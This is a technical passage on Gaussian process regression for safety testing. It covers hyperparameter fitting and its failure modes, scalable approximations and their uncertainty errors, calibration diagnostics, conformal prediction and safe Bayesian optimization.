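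The first term measures data fit, the second measures complexity, and the third is a constant. If each result is predicted from the ones before it, the data-fit term is −½ times the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by its predicted variance. The complexity term is minus the sum of the logarithms of the predicted standard deviations. So the complexity term rewards narrow predictions, and the data-fit term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted standard deviation. Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, describe the complexity term as a penalty on the volume of possible data sets that the model could explain.

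The table gives both terms, without the constant, for two noiseless tests at x = 0 and x = 1. The results are 1 and 0.5 in one case and 1 and 1 in the other.

| Length scale | Complexity term | Data fit for 1 and 0.5 | Total | Data fit for 1 and 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.57 | −0.56 | −0.88 | −0.87 |
| 1 | 0.23 | −0.51 | −0.28 | −0.62 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.83 | −0.08 | −0.53 | 0.22 |
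| 5 | 1.62 | −3.44 | −1.82 | −0.50 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 3.91 | −312.8 | −308.9 | −0.50 | 3.41 |

For the results 1 and 0.5, the marginal likelihood peaks at a length scale of about 1.9, but the peak is very flat. The marginal likelihood is only 1.6 times as high at a length scale of 2 as at 0.5. However, the posterior standard deviation at x = 2 is 0.99 with the shorter length scale and 0.30 with the longer one. Reporting only the best fit would discard the shorter length scale, even though the data provide little evidence against it.

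### Running the fit

A typical fit goes as follows:

1. Divide each input by the range expected in use, so that a length scale of 1 has the same meaning for all of them. This doesn't change the family of models, but it makes the search easier.
2. Search over the logarithms of the hyperparameters. This keeps them positive and treats doubling and halving as steps of equal size.
3. Start from values that gave believable draws from the prior. Repeated tests at the same input provide a starting value for the noise.
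4. Climb to a peak with a gradient-based optimiser. The gradient has an exact formula.
5. Restart ten or more times from random values. The slowly varying and rapidly varying explanations of the same data can each have a peak.
6. Set limits. The smallest gap between tests is a sensible lower limit for a length scale, because anything much shorter looks like noise. A few times the input's range is a sensible upper limit. The noise should not fall below the known precision of the measurement.

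Every peak whose log marginal likelihood is within about 2 of the best is worth checking afterwards. If these peaks give very different uncertainty bands at the inputs of interest, the data are not enough to choose between them. If an estimate ends up at one of the limits, its value was set by the user's choice of that limit.

### When maximum likelihood fails

In the table's last column, the total keeps rising with the length scale and has no peak. As the correlation between the two results approaches 1, the second prediction narrows, and its error shrinks faster than its width. The fitted length scale is therefore infinite, and the posterior variance is zero everywhere.

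Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove that the estimated length scale is infinite for any Matérn kernel when the data are noiseless and the results all differ from the prior mean by the same amount, even if there are only two results. They prove the same for the squared exponential kernel with one input. If the differences are not all equal, the Matérn estimate is finite, but it can still be absurd. With a squared exponential kernel, results of 1.00 and 0.99 at x = 0 and x = 1 give a length scale of about 100. After these two tests, the posterior standard deviation at x = 2 is about 0.00014.

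The problem is ill-posed because tiny changes in the data can completely change the predicted distribution. Karvonen and Oates show that the estimate can still be infinite if the user tries an obvious fix, such as also fitting the signal variance, estimating a trend in the mean function, or replacing the marginal likelihood with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each result from the others and scores the prediction.

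Constant data are quite likely in safety testing. If a tester converts passes and failures to log-odds and fits them without noise, the data are constant as long as every test passes. The difference between two simulators may also be constant over the tested range. When the tests form a grid and each input has its own length scale, the fitted length scale goes to infinity for any input along which the results don't change. If a detector scores the same in clear air and light mist, the fitted model will be as certain about thick fog as it is about those two conditions.

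Adding a noise term keeps the posterior variance above zero, but the variance can still be small. With ten tests, a signal variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an infinite length scale gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.03 at every input, no matter how far it is from the tests. Karvonen and Oates also found, in an example with three observations, that assuming enough noise made the estimated length scale infinite even when the three observed values differed.

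Several signs can give the failure away:

- The length scale is at its upper limit or many times the tested range.
- The band hardly widens beyond the last test.
- Dropping one result changes the band greatly.
- The software reports a nearly singular covariance matrix, since a very long length scale makes its rows almost identical.

Karvonen and Oates recommend that, when a model has no noise term, the software check for constant data and warn the user. This check takes little compute, but it would miss data that are nearly constant, such as results of 1.00 and 0.99.

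### Hyperpriors, averaging and known roughness

One remedy is to add the logarithm of a hyperprior, a prior distribution on the hyperparameters, to the log marginal likelihood before the search. Karvonen and Oates prove that the estimate of the length scale ℓ is then finite for any data if the hyperprior's tail is thin enough. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and n tests, a tail that falls faster than ℓ^(−νn) is sufficient. A log-normal hyperprior always meets this condition, while a tail that follows a fixed power of ℓ stops meeting it as tests accumulate. They consider the approach rather arbitrary because the hyperprior determines the estimate. Still, using a hyperprior seems better than leaving the choice to an optimiser when an engineer can defend a plausible range of length scales.

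A point estimate with a hyperprior still ignores the other plausible values. A fully Bayesian model averages over them, weighting each by its posterior probability. Suppose the length scales 0.5, 1 and 2 are equally likely beforehand. After results of 1 and 0.5, their probabilities are 25%, 34% and 41%. The averaged prediction at x = 2 has a standard deviation of 0.68, compared with 0.30 for a length scale of 2 alone. Real problems typically require drawing hundreds of hyperparameter settings from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and each prediction then requires a Gaussian process for every setting. Averaging can still understate the uncertainty, since the standard deviation should be 0.99 if the right length scale is 0.5.

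Knowing how fast the function can change also helps to rule out long length scales. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derive bounds on the derivatives of functions drawn from the prior, and use them as constraints when maximising the likelihood. For a squared exponential kernel, the slope has standard deviation s/ℓ. Suppose an engineer knows that a position error can change by 0.2 metres per metre travelled, and wants that slope to be at most two standard deviations under the prior. Then s/ℓ must be at least 0.1. If s is 1 metre, the length scale can be at most 10 metres, even if the results look constant. The constraint depends on how accurately the engineer knows the steepest slope.

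### A band that allows for a range of hyperparameters

Capone and colleagues construct a band around one fitted mean that is wide enough for every plausible setting. For unknown length scales, the method has five steps:

1. Choose a hyperprior and compute the posterior distribution of the length scales.
2. Find a lower and an upper value for each length scale so that together the intervals contain the true length scales with probability 1 − δ. The experiments use δ = 0.05 and look for the smallest such box.
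3. Compute the posterior mean with ordinary fitted length scales inside the box.
4. Compute the posterior standard deviation with the shortest length scales in the box.
5. Multiply this standard deviation by a scaling factor.

The factor in the theorem is

γ (√β + 2‖y‖/σ).

Here √β is the largest factor needed for any single setting in the box, ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared results, σ is the noise standard deviation, and γ² is the product of the ratios of upper to lower length scales. Multiplying by γ covers any case where a longer length scale gives more uncertainty than the shortest. The term 2‖y‖/σ allows for the difference between the fitted mean and the mean under the true length scales. If the function is a draw from a Gaussian process whose hyperparameters came from the hyperprior, the band contains the whole function with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the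 failure probability allowed for a single setting.

The theorem's factor is far too large for practical use. For results of 1 and 0.5, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, length scales between 0.5 and 2, and β = 2, it is about 48. Most of this comes from the allowance for differences between means, although the means at x = 2 in the noiseless example differ by less than 0.05. Capone and colleagues note that users can choose a smaller allowance if they find that the differences are small. In their experiments, they dropped the allowance, set γ to 1 and used √2 standard deviations either side of the mean for every method. The experiments therefore test the use of short length scales but not the guaranteed band.

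The table gives the share of test results outside the band. The standard model uses the maximum likelihood hyperparameters.

| Data set | Inputs | Training points | Robust band | Standard | Fully Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | 1 | 50 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Wine quality | 11 | 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
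| Robot arm torques | 21 | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Robot arm torques | 21 | 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not run |

The robust band did best or tied for best on every data set. But the comparison gives only the misses and not the widths, and a band can avoid misses by being very wide. The published formula also compares noisy test results with a band for the noise-free function, so some of the misses may be due to noise. That could explain why the robust band missed more house prices with 450 training points than with 50, since more data narrow the band but don't reduce the scatter in prices. The team had to centre the hyperprior on the fitted values for the larger robot-arm sets, so the band for those sets depends partly on how strongly they centred it.

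They also used the band to control a simulated one-joint arm with a motor, learning its dynamics from only ten data points. The controller corrected errors more forcefully where the band was wider. In 100 simulations from random starting positions, the robust version brought the tracking error within the chosen limit, while the standard and fully Bayesian versions did not. The hyperprior allowed length scales only up to 0.01, so the robust controller's strong corrections probably came more from the prior than from the ten data points.

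For a small safety study, the most useful part of the method is probably its fourth step, recomputing the band with the shortest length scale that is consistent with the data and that the engineer considers plausible. This takes one extra calculation.

### The cost of exact inference

In practice, software doesn't invert K + σ²I. It computes the Cholesky factor L, a lower triangular matrix with LLᵀ = K + σ²I, and then works with L:

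1. Solve Lz = y − m and then Lᵀa = z. Triangular systems are quick to solve, one unknown at a time.
2. The posterior mean at x is m(x) + c(x)ᵀa.
3. Solve Lv = c(x). The posterior variance is k(x, x) − vᵀv.
4. The log determinant in the marginal likelihood is twice the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries.

Computing L takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations, so doubling the number of tests makes it eight times slower. Fitting the hyperparameters means repeating this factorisation for every setting the optimiser tries. The matrix also has to fit in memory, and at 8 bytes per number it takes up 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 tests and 80 gigabytes for 100,000.

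Exact inference is practical on larger data sets than many people assume. In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the running times of exact inference, SVGP (a widely used approximation) and their new method, CaGP-Opt, on a graphics processor. The times include fitting the hyperparameters.

| Data points | Exact: time, error | SVGP: time, error | CaGP-Opt: time, error |
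|---|---|---|---|
| 5,288 | 1 min, 0.001 | 2 min, 0.006 | 1 min, 0.004 |
| 15,642 | 7 min, 0.006 | 7 min, 0.020 | 8 min, 0.018 |
| 391,387 | not run | 2 h 8 min, 0.277 | 2 h 12 min, 0.159 |
| 1,844,352 | not run | 5 h 8 min, 0.029 | 4 h 33 min, 0.030 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors on held-out data. On the two smaller sets, exact inference was about as fast as the approximations and much more accurate.

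### Inducing points

Inducing-point methods summarise the data by the function's values at m chosen inputs, where m is much smaller than n. They replace the covariance matrix K with

Q = K_fu K_uu⁻¹ K_uf,

where K_uu contains the prior covariances among the inducing points, and K_fu and K_uf contain those between the tested inputs and the inducing points. The cost falls from the order of n³ to nm². For 100,000 tests and 1,000 inducing points, that is a factor of 10,000. The optimiser usually chooses the inducing points together with the hyperparameters.

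Bauer and colleagues compare two influential versions. The first, FITC, makes up for the lost variance by adding extra noise, which is zero at an inducing point and grows with distance from it. The optimiser can place inducing points next to results that happen to lie near the mean, use the extra noise to account for the others, and then lower the ordinary noise variance. FITC therefore tends to underestimate the noise. On 100 data points, the exact model estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274, while the best FITC fit with eight inducing points estimated almost zero. Even with an inducing point at every test, where FITC matches exact inference, further optimisation moved it away from the exact answer.

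The second version, which is variational, maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Adding an inducing point either raises this bound or leaves it unchanged. The method tends to overstate the noise because it counts whatever the inducing points can't represent as noise. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) describes it as the more robust way to fit hyperparameters, but notes that earlier comparisons found its predictions less accurate than FITC's.

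Overestimating the noise can be unsafe, because the variational method can also understate uncertainty about the function itself. Wenger and colleagues explain that SVGP, a variational method that trains on small batches, treats inducing points as if they were observations. If an inducing point lies far from the data, the posterior variance there can be almost zero, with nearly all the remaining spread attributed to noise. The total band may look wide enough, but a tester who chooses the next test by posterior standard deviation would conclude that little is left to learn in a place nobody has tested.

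### Random features

Random Fourier features use the fact that a stationary kernel with signal variance 1 is an average of cosines. For a squared exponential kernel with one input and length scale ℓ, the correlation at distance r is the average of cos(ωr) over frequencies ω drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ. A computer draws D/2 frequencies and uses the sine and cosine of each as features. The function becomes a weighted sum of D features with random normal weights, so fitting it is ordinary Bayesian linear regression. The time for the main computations grows as nD² and D³ instead of n³.

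*On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) gives the variance of the approximate correlation as

[1 + k(2r) − 2k(r)²] / D.

At long distances, where k is near zero, the typical error with D features is 1/√D. With 100 features, two unrelated inputs can easily appear to have a correlation of 0.1 or −0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 features.

The more serious problem is that the model has only D weights, so data in one region can determine weights that also fix the function everywhere else, as with a straight line. If the tests effectively determine 400 out of 500 weights, only about a fifth of the prior variance is left on average far from the data. The posterior standard deviation there is about 0.45, when it should be 1. Researchers call this variance starvation, and it gets worse with more data.

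*Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) shows visibly poor predictions away from the data with 2,000 features and 1,000 data points. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the same effect with 500 features. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) found that random features severely understated the uncertainty with 5,000 training points and the exact model's hyperparameters. Choosing the frequencies by a deterministic rule, as some predictive controllers do, reduces the random error, but some of these rules also caused variance starvation. Variance starvation is still a concern in exploration, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes it to the fixed set of features. It is among the worst errors an approximation can make in safety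 testing, because the false confidence appears where there are no tests.

The remedy is to use random features only for the prior, which they represent well. *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the formula for a prior mean of zero. Draw a function g from the approximate prior and a vector e of simulated noise, and compute

g(x) + c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − g(X) − e),

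where g(X) lists the drawn function's values at the tested inputs. The second part corrects the draw so that it agrees with the data. Far from the data, c(x) is near zero, the correction disappears, and the draws have their full prior variance. The correction still involves the n-by-n matrix, so this fixes the uncertainty but not the cost of a large data set.

### Counting unfinished computation as doubt

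An approximation leaves some of the information in the data unused. In *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022) treat the effect of this as a further source of uncertainty. At each step, their algorithm takes one weighted sum of the results and updates the Gaussian process on it exactly. After i steps, the algorithm has the exact posterior given only those i sums. The variance of this posterior can't be lower than the variance given all n results, and the two are equal after at most n steps if the sums use linearly independent weights.

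Suppose there are noiseless tests at x = 0 and x = 2, the length scale is 1, and we want to predict the value at x = 1. The exact posterior standard deviation is 0.59. If the algorithm stops after using only the first result, it gives 0.80. If its first step uses the sum of the two results, it gives 0.59 after that step, because by symmetry only the sum matters at the midpoint. A good choice of sums can save a lot of computation, while a poor one makes the band wider but never too narrow.

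Wenger and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound. If the function's RKHS norm (its size and roughness as measured using the kernel with noise included) is at most 1, the error of the approximate mean at an untested input is at most the square root of the sum of the reported variance and the noise variance. In their experiments on data sets of about 5,000 to 57,000 points, the method predicted better than SVGP with the same inducing points, even though they had chosen the hyperparameters to suit SVGP. But the computation for each step grows as n².

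CaGP-Opt, the 2024 method in the timing table, reduces this to linear growth by dividing the data into blocks and taking one weighted sum from each. It learns the weights together with the hyperparameters. On the set of 1.8 million points, Wenger and colleagues found that its 95% intervals had coverage closer to 95% than SVGP's. It was not always more accurate, and it works only for regression with normal noise, so it cannot use the Bernoulli treatment of pass/fail results.

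The guarantee relates the approximate variance to the exact variance for the same hyperparameters. If the length scale is four times too long, both variances can be far too small.

### Choosing by the amount of data

The boundaries in this table are rough, and they assume only a few inputs.

| Number of tests | Computation | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 30 | Exact | Use a hyperprior based on engineering knowledge, average over the settings, and also compute the band for the shortest plausible length scale |
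| 30 to 2,000 | Exact | Maximise the likelihood with restarts, then average, which is still affordable |
| 2,000 to 15,000 | Exact, on a graphics processor | Maximise the likelihood, then compare the bands from a few other settings that fit almost as well |
| More than 15,000 | CaGP-Opt for measured margins, or a variational method for pass/fail results | Check the fitted noise against repeated tests, and the length scales against an exact fit to a subset |

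Fifty tests are very few for a model with 13 inputs and a length scale for each. The total number of data points can also be misleading when most of them come from routine conditions. A million recorded landings with only a dozen in fog provide very little information about the length scale for visibility, so that part of the model needs the same care as a study with a dozen tests.

An approximation for a large data set can be checked quickly in two ways. The first is to compute the posterior standard deviation at an input far from every test. With a stationary kernel, it should be close to the prior standard deviation. If it isn't, either the approximation underestimates the variance or the length scale is very long. The second is to run exact inference on the 2,000 tests nearest to an input that matters, with the same hyperparameters. Leaving out data never lowers the posterior variance,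 so the standard deviation from this subset is at least as large as the exact one for the full data set. If the approximation gives a much smaller value, the subset's value is safer to use.

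## Testing whether the stated uncertainty is right

A fitted model's uncertainty estimates can be precise but wrong, even with plenty of data. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, cite a proof by Hadji and Szabó about squared exponential kernels whose length scale is chosen by maximum likelihood. For a large class of functions, the coverage of the model's credible sets falls towards zero as data accumulate. Pion and Vazquez also fitted a Matérn model to 150 values of a standard test function and checked it at 1,500 new inputs. The maximum likelihood hyperparameters gave accurate predictions but poorly calibrated uncertainty. Detecting such miscalibration requires comparing the predictions with results that were not used to fit the model.

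### Held-out coverage

The simplest check is to set some tests aside, fit the model to the others, and count how many held-out results fall inside their 95% intervals. The intervals should include the noise variance, because measurements vary more than the function does. Suppose 180 of 200 results fall inside. The expected number is 190, and if the tests are independent, the count has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 3.1. The shortfall is 3.2 standard deviations, and a correct model would produce a count this low only about 0.3% of the time.

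But errors at similar inputs are usually correlated, so the count is weaker evidence. In an extreme case, the 200 tests are 20 groups of ten near-identical conditions, and each group's results fall either all inside or all outside. The standard deviation of the count is then 9.7, and a correct model would have 180 or fewer results inside about a quarter of the time. Consecutive video frames from a taxiing aircraft could easily be correlated like this.

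Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, recommend using simulation to judge the observed coverage. The tester draws many sets of results from the model's joint predictive distribution at the test inputs, computes the coverage of each set, and checks how often it is at least as low as the observed coverage. In their example with 25 tests, the simulated coverage had a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 from the binomial formula.

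Coverage is also an average over inputs. If it is 98% on nine tenths of the inputs and 68% on the tenth nearest the failure boundary, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 95%, exactly what 95% intervals should give. Among 200 random tests, about 20 would be near the boundary, and about six of those would fall outside their intervals when the tester should expect one. The excess is easy to see, but only if the tester counts that group separately. The groups should be based on predicted margins instead of measured ones, because unusually bad measurements often have large errors, and even a correct model has low coverage among them.

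Even if the coverage is right at every input, the function may still leave the band somewhere. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ten independent points that are each safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is about 0.20.

### Standardized residuals

Coverage treats a result just outside its interval the same as one that is wildly off. The standardized residual keeps the size of the error:

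z = (y − μₙ(x)) / √(kₙ(x, x) + σ²).

If the model is right, these residuals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 200 of them, about nine should lie beyond ±2 and perhaps one beyond ±3. A residual of 6 is a serious problem even if the 95% intervals have exactly 95% coverage.

Plotting the residuals against the predictions, against each input, and against the distance to the nearest training test helps. So does a histogram of Φ(z), the percentile at which each result fell in its predicted distribution. The histogram should be flat. A U shape means the bands are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

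A model can have a flat histogram and still be useless. Pion and Vazquez construct a model for a constant function, and its predicted mean ranges over the whole number line as the input changes. The model is still perfectly calibrated, because its errors have exactly the right distribution. Model comparisons should therefore also use a proper scoring rule, such as the average log density that each model gave to the held-out results. Narrow predictions score better under such a rule, as long as the results support them.

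### Leave-one-out prediction

When tests are too expensive to set aside, each result can be predicted from all the others. This doesn't require n separate fits. Write A = K + σ²I for the covariance matrix of the results. Rasmussen and Williams give the formulas

yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ = [A⁻¹(y − m)]ᵢ / [A⁻¹]ᵢᵢ and variance₋ᵢ = 1 / [A⁻¹]ᵢᵢ,

where μ₋ᵢ is the prediction of result i without using it, and the variance includes the noise. They work because each diagonal entry of an inverse covariance matrix is the reciprocal of one variable's variance given all the others.

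For noiseless results of 1 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, with unit length scale and signal variance, both diagonal entries of A⁻¹ are 1.58, so both leave-one-out variances are 0.63. The first entry of A⁻¹y is 1.10, so the leave-one-out error at x = 0 is 1.10/1.58 = 0.70. Direct calculation agrees: the second result alone predicts 0.607 × 0.5 = 0.30, and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Dividing this error by the standard deviation of 0.80 gives a standardized residual of 0.88.

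These formulas keep the hyperparameters fixed, although the omitted result helped to choose them. The check is therefore somewhat lenient, especially with few tests. It is also too lenient when every test has a near-duplicate, because the duplicate stays in the data. Leaving out a whole group B of similar tests at once is then better. The vector of errors becomes ([A⁻¹]_BB)⁻¹[A⁻¹(y − m)]_B, and its covariance matrix is ([A⁻¹]_BB)⁻¹. Pion and Vazquez warn that reusing data in this way introduces biases, and recommend judging calibration on an independent set of tests.

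### Joint tests

These checks use only the diagonal of the predictive covariance matrix, so they do not test the correlations between errors at different inputs. Those correlations matter for any claim about several inputs together. For example, if the errors in 100 predicted scores each have a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.1 if the errors are independent and 0.71 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, even though the individual intervals are the same in both cases.

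The squared Mahalanobis distance uses the full matrix. For m held-out results with predicted means μ and predictive covariance V, including noise, it is

D² = (y − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y − μ).

If the model is right and its hyperparameters are known, D² has a chi-squared distribution with mean m and standard deviation √(2m). Suppose a model gives the errors at two neighbouring inputs a correlation of 0.9. Standardized residuals of 1 and 1 give D² = 1.05, which is unremarkable. Residuals of 1 and −1 give D² = 20, which a correct model would exceed only once in about 22,000 pairs. Each residual is ordinary by itself, but under the model the two errors would almost certainly be similar.

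Bastos and O'Hagan found this kind of failure in a function of two inputs, with 20 training runs and 25 held-out runs. Of the 25 held-out results, 23 were inside their 95% intervals, and the squared standardized residuals added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25. But D² was 70.4, compared with an expected value of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.4 after allowing for the estimated signal variance.

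To find the source of such a failure, one can split D² into whitened residuals. If L is the Cholesky factor of V, the entries of L⁻¹(y − μ) should be independent standard normals, and their squares add up to D². Each entry is the error at one test that remains after using the errors at the tests before it. Bastos and O'Hagan use pivoting to put the most uncertain test first, then the one that is most uncertain given the first, and so on. According to the model, the last tests can be predicted well from their neighbours, so large residuals there suggest that the length scales are too long or the kernel is wrong.

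In their example, the two large residuals were at the end, both at low values of the first input. Refitting with the held-out runs and five new ones added to the training data lowered the first length scale from 0.24 to 0.18 and raised the signal variance from 3.3 to 4.9. On a fresh set of tests, D² was still higher than expected, but by much less.

Joint tests can also help to choose a kernel. Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, took noisy samples of a function drawn from a Matérn 3/2 prior and fitted three models, each checked on 80 held-out points:

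| Kernel in the fitted model | D² (expected value 80) | Chance of a value at least this high if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 129 | 0.04% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 85.8 | 31% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 80.7 | 46% |

The test clearly rejected the squared exponential but could not distinguish between the two Matérn kernels. Ngom also describes a search algorithm for manufacturing settings that took 136 rounds to converge because its predictive covariance was wrong. It converged in 18 rounds once it was changed to add a term to the kernel whenever D² was implausible.

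D² can look reasonable even when some residuals are too large and others too small, so the histogram of whitened residuals is worth checking too. Numerical problems can also distort D². In *Interpolating between small- and large-g expansions using Bayesian Model Mixing* (2022), a physics paper, a squared exponential kernel made the covariance matrix almost singular, which made D² enormous. The paper spaces its test points so that few lie within one length scale of each other. Points spaced too widely, however, have almost no correlation to test.

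### From symptoms to causes

The first three rows of this table follow Bastos and O'Hagan and a software guide based on their work, mogp-emulator's *Procedure*.

| Symptom | Likely cause | A way to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Very small residuals close to training tests, and small whitened residuals at the end of the pivoted list | Length scale too short | Refit with the held-out tests included and see whether the length scale rises |
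| Large residuals close to training tests, and large whitened residuals at the end of the list | Length scale too long | Add tests close to existing ones and refit |
| Whitened residuals too large or too small at the start of the list | Signal variance too low or too high, or different in different regions | Compare the residuals region by region |
| Repeated tests at one input scatter more or less than predicted | Noise variance too low or too high | Estimate the noise from the repeats alone |
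| Large residuals of opposite sign on either side of a line in the input space | Unmodelled switch | Run a row of closely spaced tests across the line |
| Good results on held-out tests but large residuals in use, often of one sign | Shifted inputs, or a condition that is not among the inputs | Compare the new inputs with the tested ones, and check what else changed |

Setting the noise too low and setting the length scale too long both produce large residuals near training tests, so one error can be mistaken for the other. Repeating tests at the same inputs distinguishes them.

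mogp-emulator's guide treats a diagnostic in the outer 5% of its expected distribution as suggestive of failure and one in the outer 0.1% as clear evidence. With dozens of residuals, a few will be in the outer 5% by chance. The usual remedy for a real failure is to add the held-out tests to the training data and refit, perhaps with a different kernel. The new model then needs new held-out tests.

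### Rescaling the variance

If the bands are too narrow by about the same factor everywhere, the tester can widen them all by that factor. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) multiplies the variance by a single factor, at least 1, chosen so that the 95% intervals contain at least 95% of the results in a validation set. In the example with 180 of 200 results inside, the tester would find the 190th smallest absolute standardized residual. If it is 2.4, the tester would multiply every standard deviation by 2.4/1.96 = 1.22.

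Rescaling by a single factor can't correct a band that is too wide in some places and too narrow in others. In the example with 98% and 68% coverage, the overall coverage is already 95%, so the factor would be 1 and the band would stay the same. If the errors near the boundary are normally distributed, the band there needs to be about twice as wide to reach 95% coverage. Rescaling also doesn't change the modelled correlations.

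Pion and Vazquez adjust the shape of the error distribution as well as its width. They keep the posterior mean but replace the normal distribution of the errors with a generalized normal distribution, which can have heavier or lighter tails, and fit it to leave-one-out residuals. This improved calibration on the test function without making the predictions less accurate.

### Conformal prediction

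Conformal methods also set the width of the band from past errors, but they come with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the kernel. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Fit the model, then compute the absolute standardized residuals of n further tests.
2. Sort them and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, use the posterior mean plus or minus q predictive standard deviations.

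With 200 tests, q is the 191st smallest residual. If the new case comes from the same source as the 200, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 191 with probability 191/201, or just over 95%. This holds however bad the model is, but a poor model gets wide intervals.

The required assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Independent draws from the operating distribution satisfy it, but tests that an algorithm picks because they look risky or informative generally don't. A finite interval needs at least 19 tests for 95% confidence and 999 for 99.9%.

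Pion and Vazquez point out that the guarantee is an average over possible data sets and may not hold for the tester's own. With 200 tests, the actual coverage typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points around 95%. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so conformal prediction would leave the 68% coverage near the failure boundary almost unchanged.

### Conformal prediction in safe optimization

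An algorithm that tunes a system by trial breaks exchangeability, because earlier results determine what it tries next. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, handle this with SAFE-BOCP, which adjusts the band after every try. The method builds on SafeOpt, which tries only settings whose predicted safety margin stays above zero after subtracting β posterior standard deviations. SafeOpt computes β from an assumed limit on the function's RKHS norm, while SAFE-BOCP sets β from the failures so far.

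The user picks a target violation rate α, the largest acceptable share of unsafe tries. After each try, the algorithm updates a running number Δ, adding η(1 − a) if the try was unsafe and subtracting ηa if it was safe. η is a step size, and a is slightly lower than α to allow for the limited length of the run. The algorithm sets the next β to the number of standard deviations that gives a normal interval with probability Δ. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm can use only the settings that the user knew to be safe at the start. Those settings never fail, so Δ then falls, which limits the total number of failures for any safety function.

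With 50 tries, α = 0.3, η = 2 and Δ starting at 0, a is 0.28. An unsafe first try raises Δ to 1.45, so the second try must use a known safe setting. If every try after the first is safe, β is 1.6 for the third try, 0.45 for the fourth and 0 for the fifth.

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP with a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt aims for no unsafe tries, but more than 30% of its tries were unsafe for a significant part of a 50-try run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its 30% target throughout and found better settings, reaching 97.5% of the best possible value compared with SafeOpt's 94.5%. In a stricter comparison, with 20 tries and a 10% target, SAFE-BOCP again met its target, while SafeOpt found better settings but only by breaking the safety limit. With the right kernel and norm limit, SafeOpt had no unsafe tries, and the two performed about equally well.

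A version for noisy safety measurements counts a try as unsafe unless the measurement clears an extra margin. It meets the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%, if the user knows a bound on the noise.

The guarantee covers the share of unsafe tries over the whole run, not the safety of any particular try. When β is 0, the algorithm may choose a setting that its model gives a 50% chance of being unsafe. It can offset such risky choices by returning to known safe settings, which improves the average but doesn't make the next risky choice any safer. The count also ignores severity, so a slight overshoot and a destroyed robot are both one violation. If the target is 0.1%, a single unsafe try in a run of fewer than 1,000 is already too many, and a method that learns from its failures can't guarantee that there will be none. The approach suits problems where failures do little harm, such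 as the film recommendations in one of the paper's experiments, much better than it suits flight tests.

### Calibration in the tail that matters

Safety decisions often depend on one threshold, such as 2 metres from the centreline. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, distinguish whether results exceed the threshold as often as predicted from whether those that do are as extreme as predicted. To check the second, they take each result above the threshold and compute its percentile within the part of its predicted distribution that is also above the threshold. These percentiles should be uniformly distributed if the predicted tail is right.

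One study simulated two equally common kinds of case with opposite errors, which cancelled out in the overall histogram. This left nothing for recalibration of the whole distribution to correct, and the average calibration error above the threshold was 6.5 percentage points. The study's method, PostTail, separately corrects the probability of exceeding the threshold and the shape of the tail, and it reduced the error to 3.6 points.

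On real data, the error fell by a smaller proportion. With neural networks on eight data sets and a threshold that about a tenth of the results exceeded, PostTail cut the average error from 17.4 to 13.6 points, while recalibrating the whole distribution cut it to 16.5. PostTail can make calibration worse when it has few exceedances to learn from. By the inequality that Shahroudi and Kull use, at 95% confidence, the estimated shape of the tail can be off by up to 30 percentage points with 20 exceedances and up to 11 with 150.

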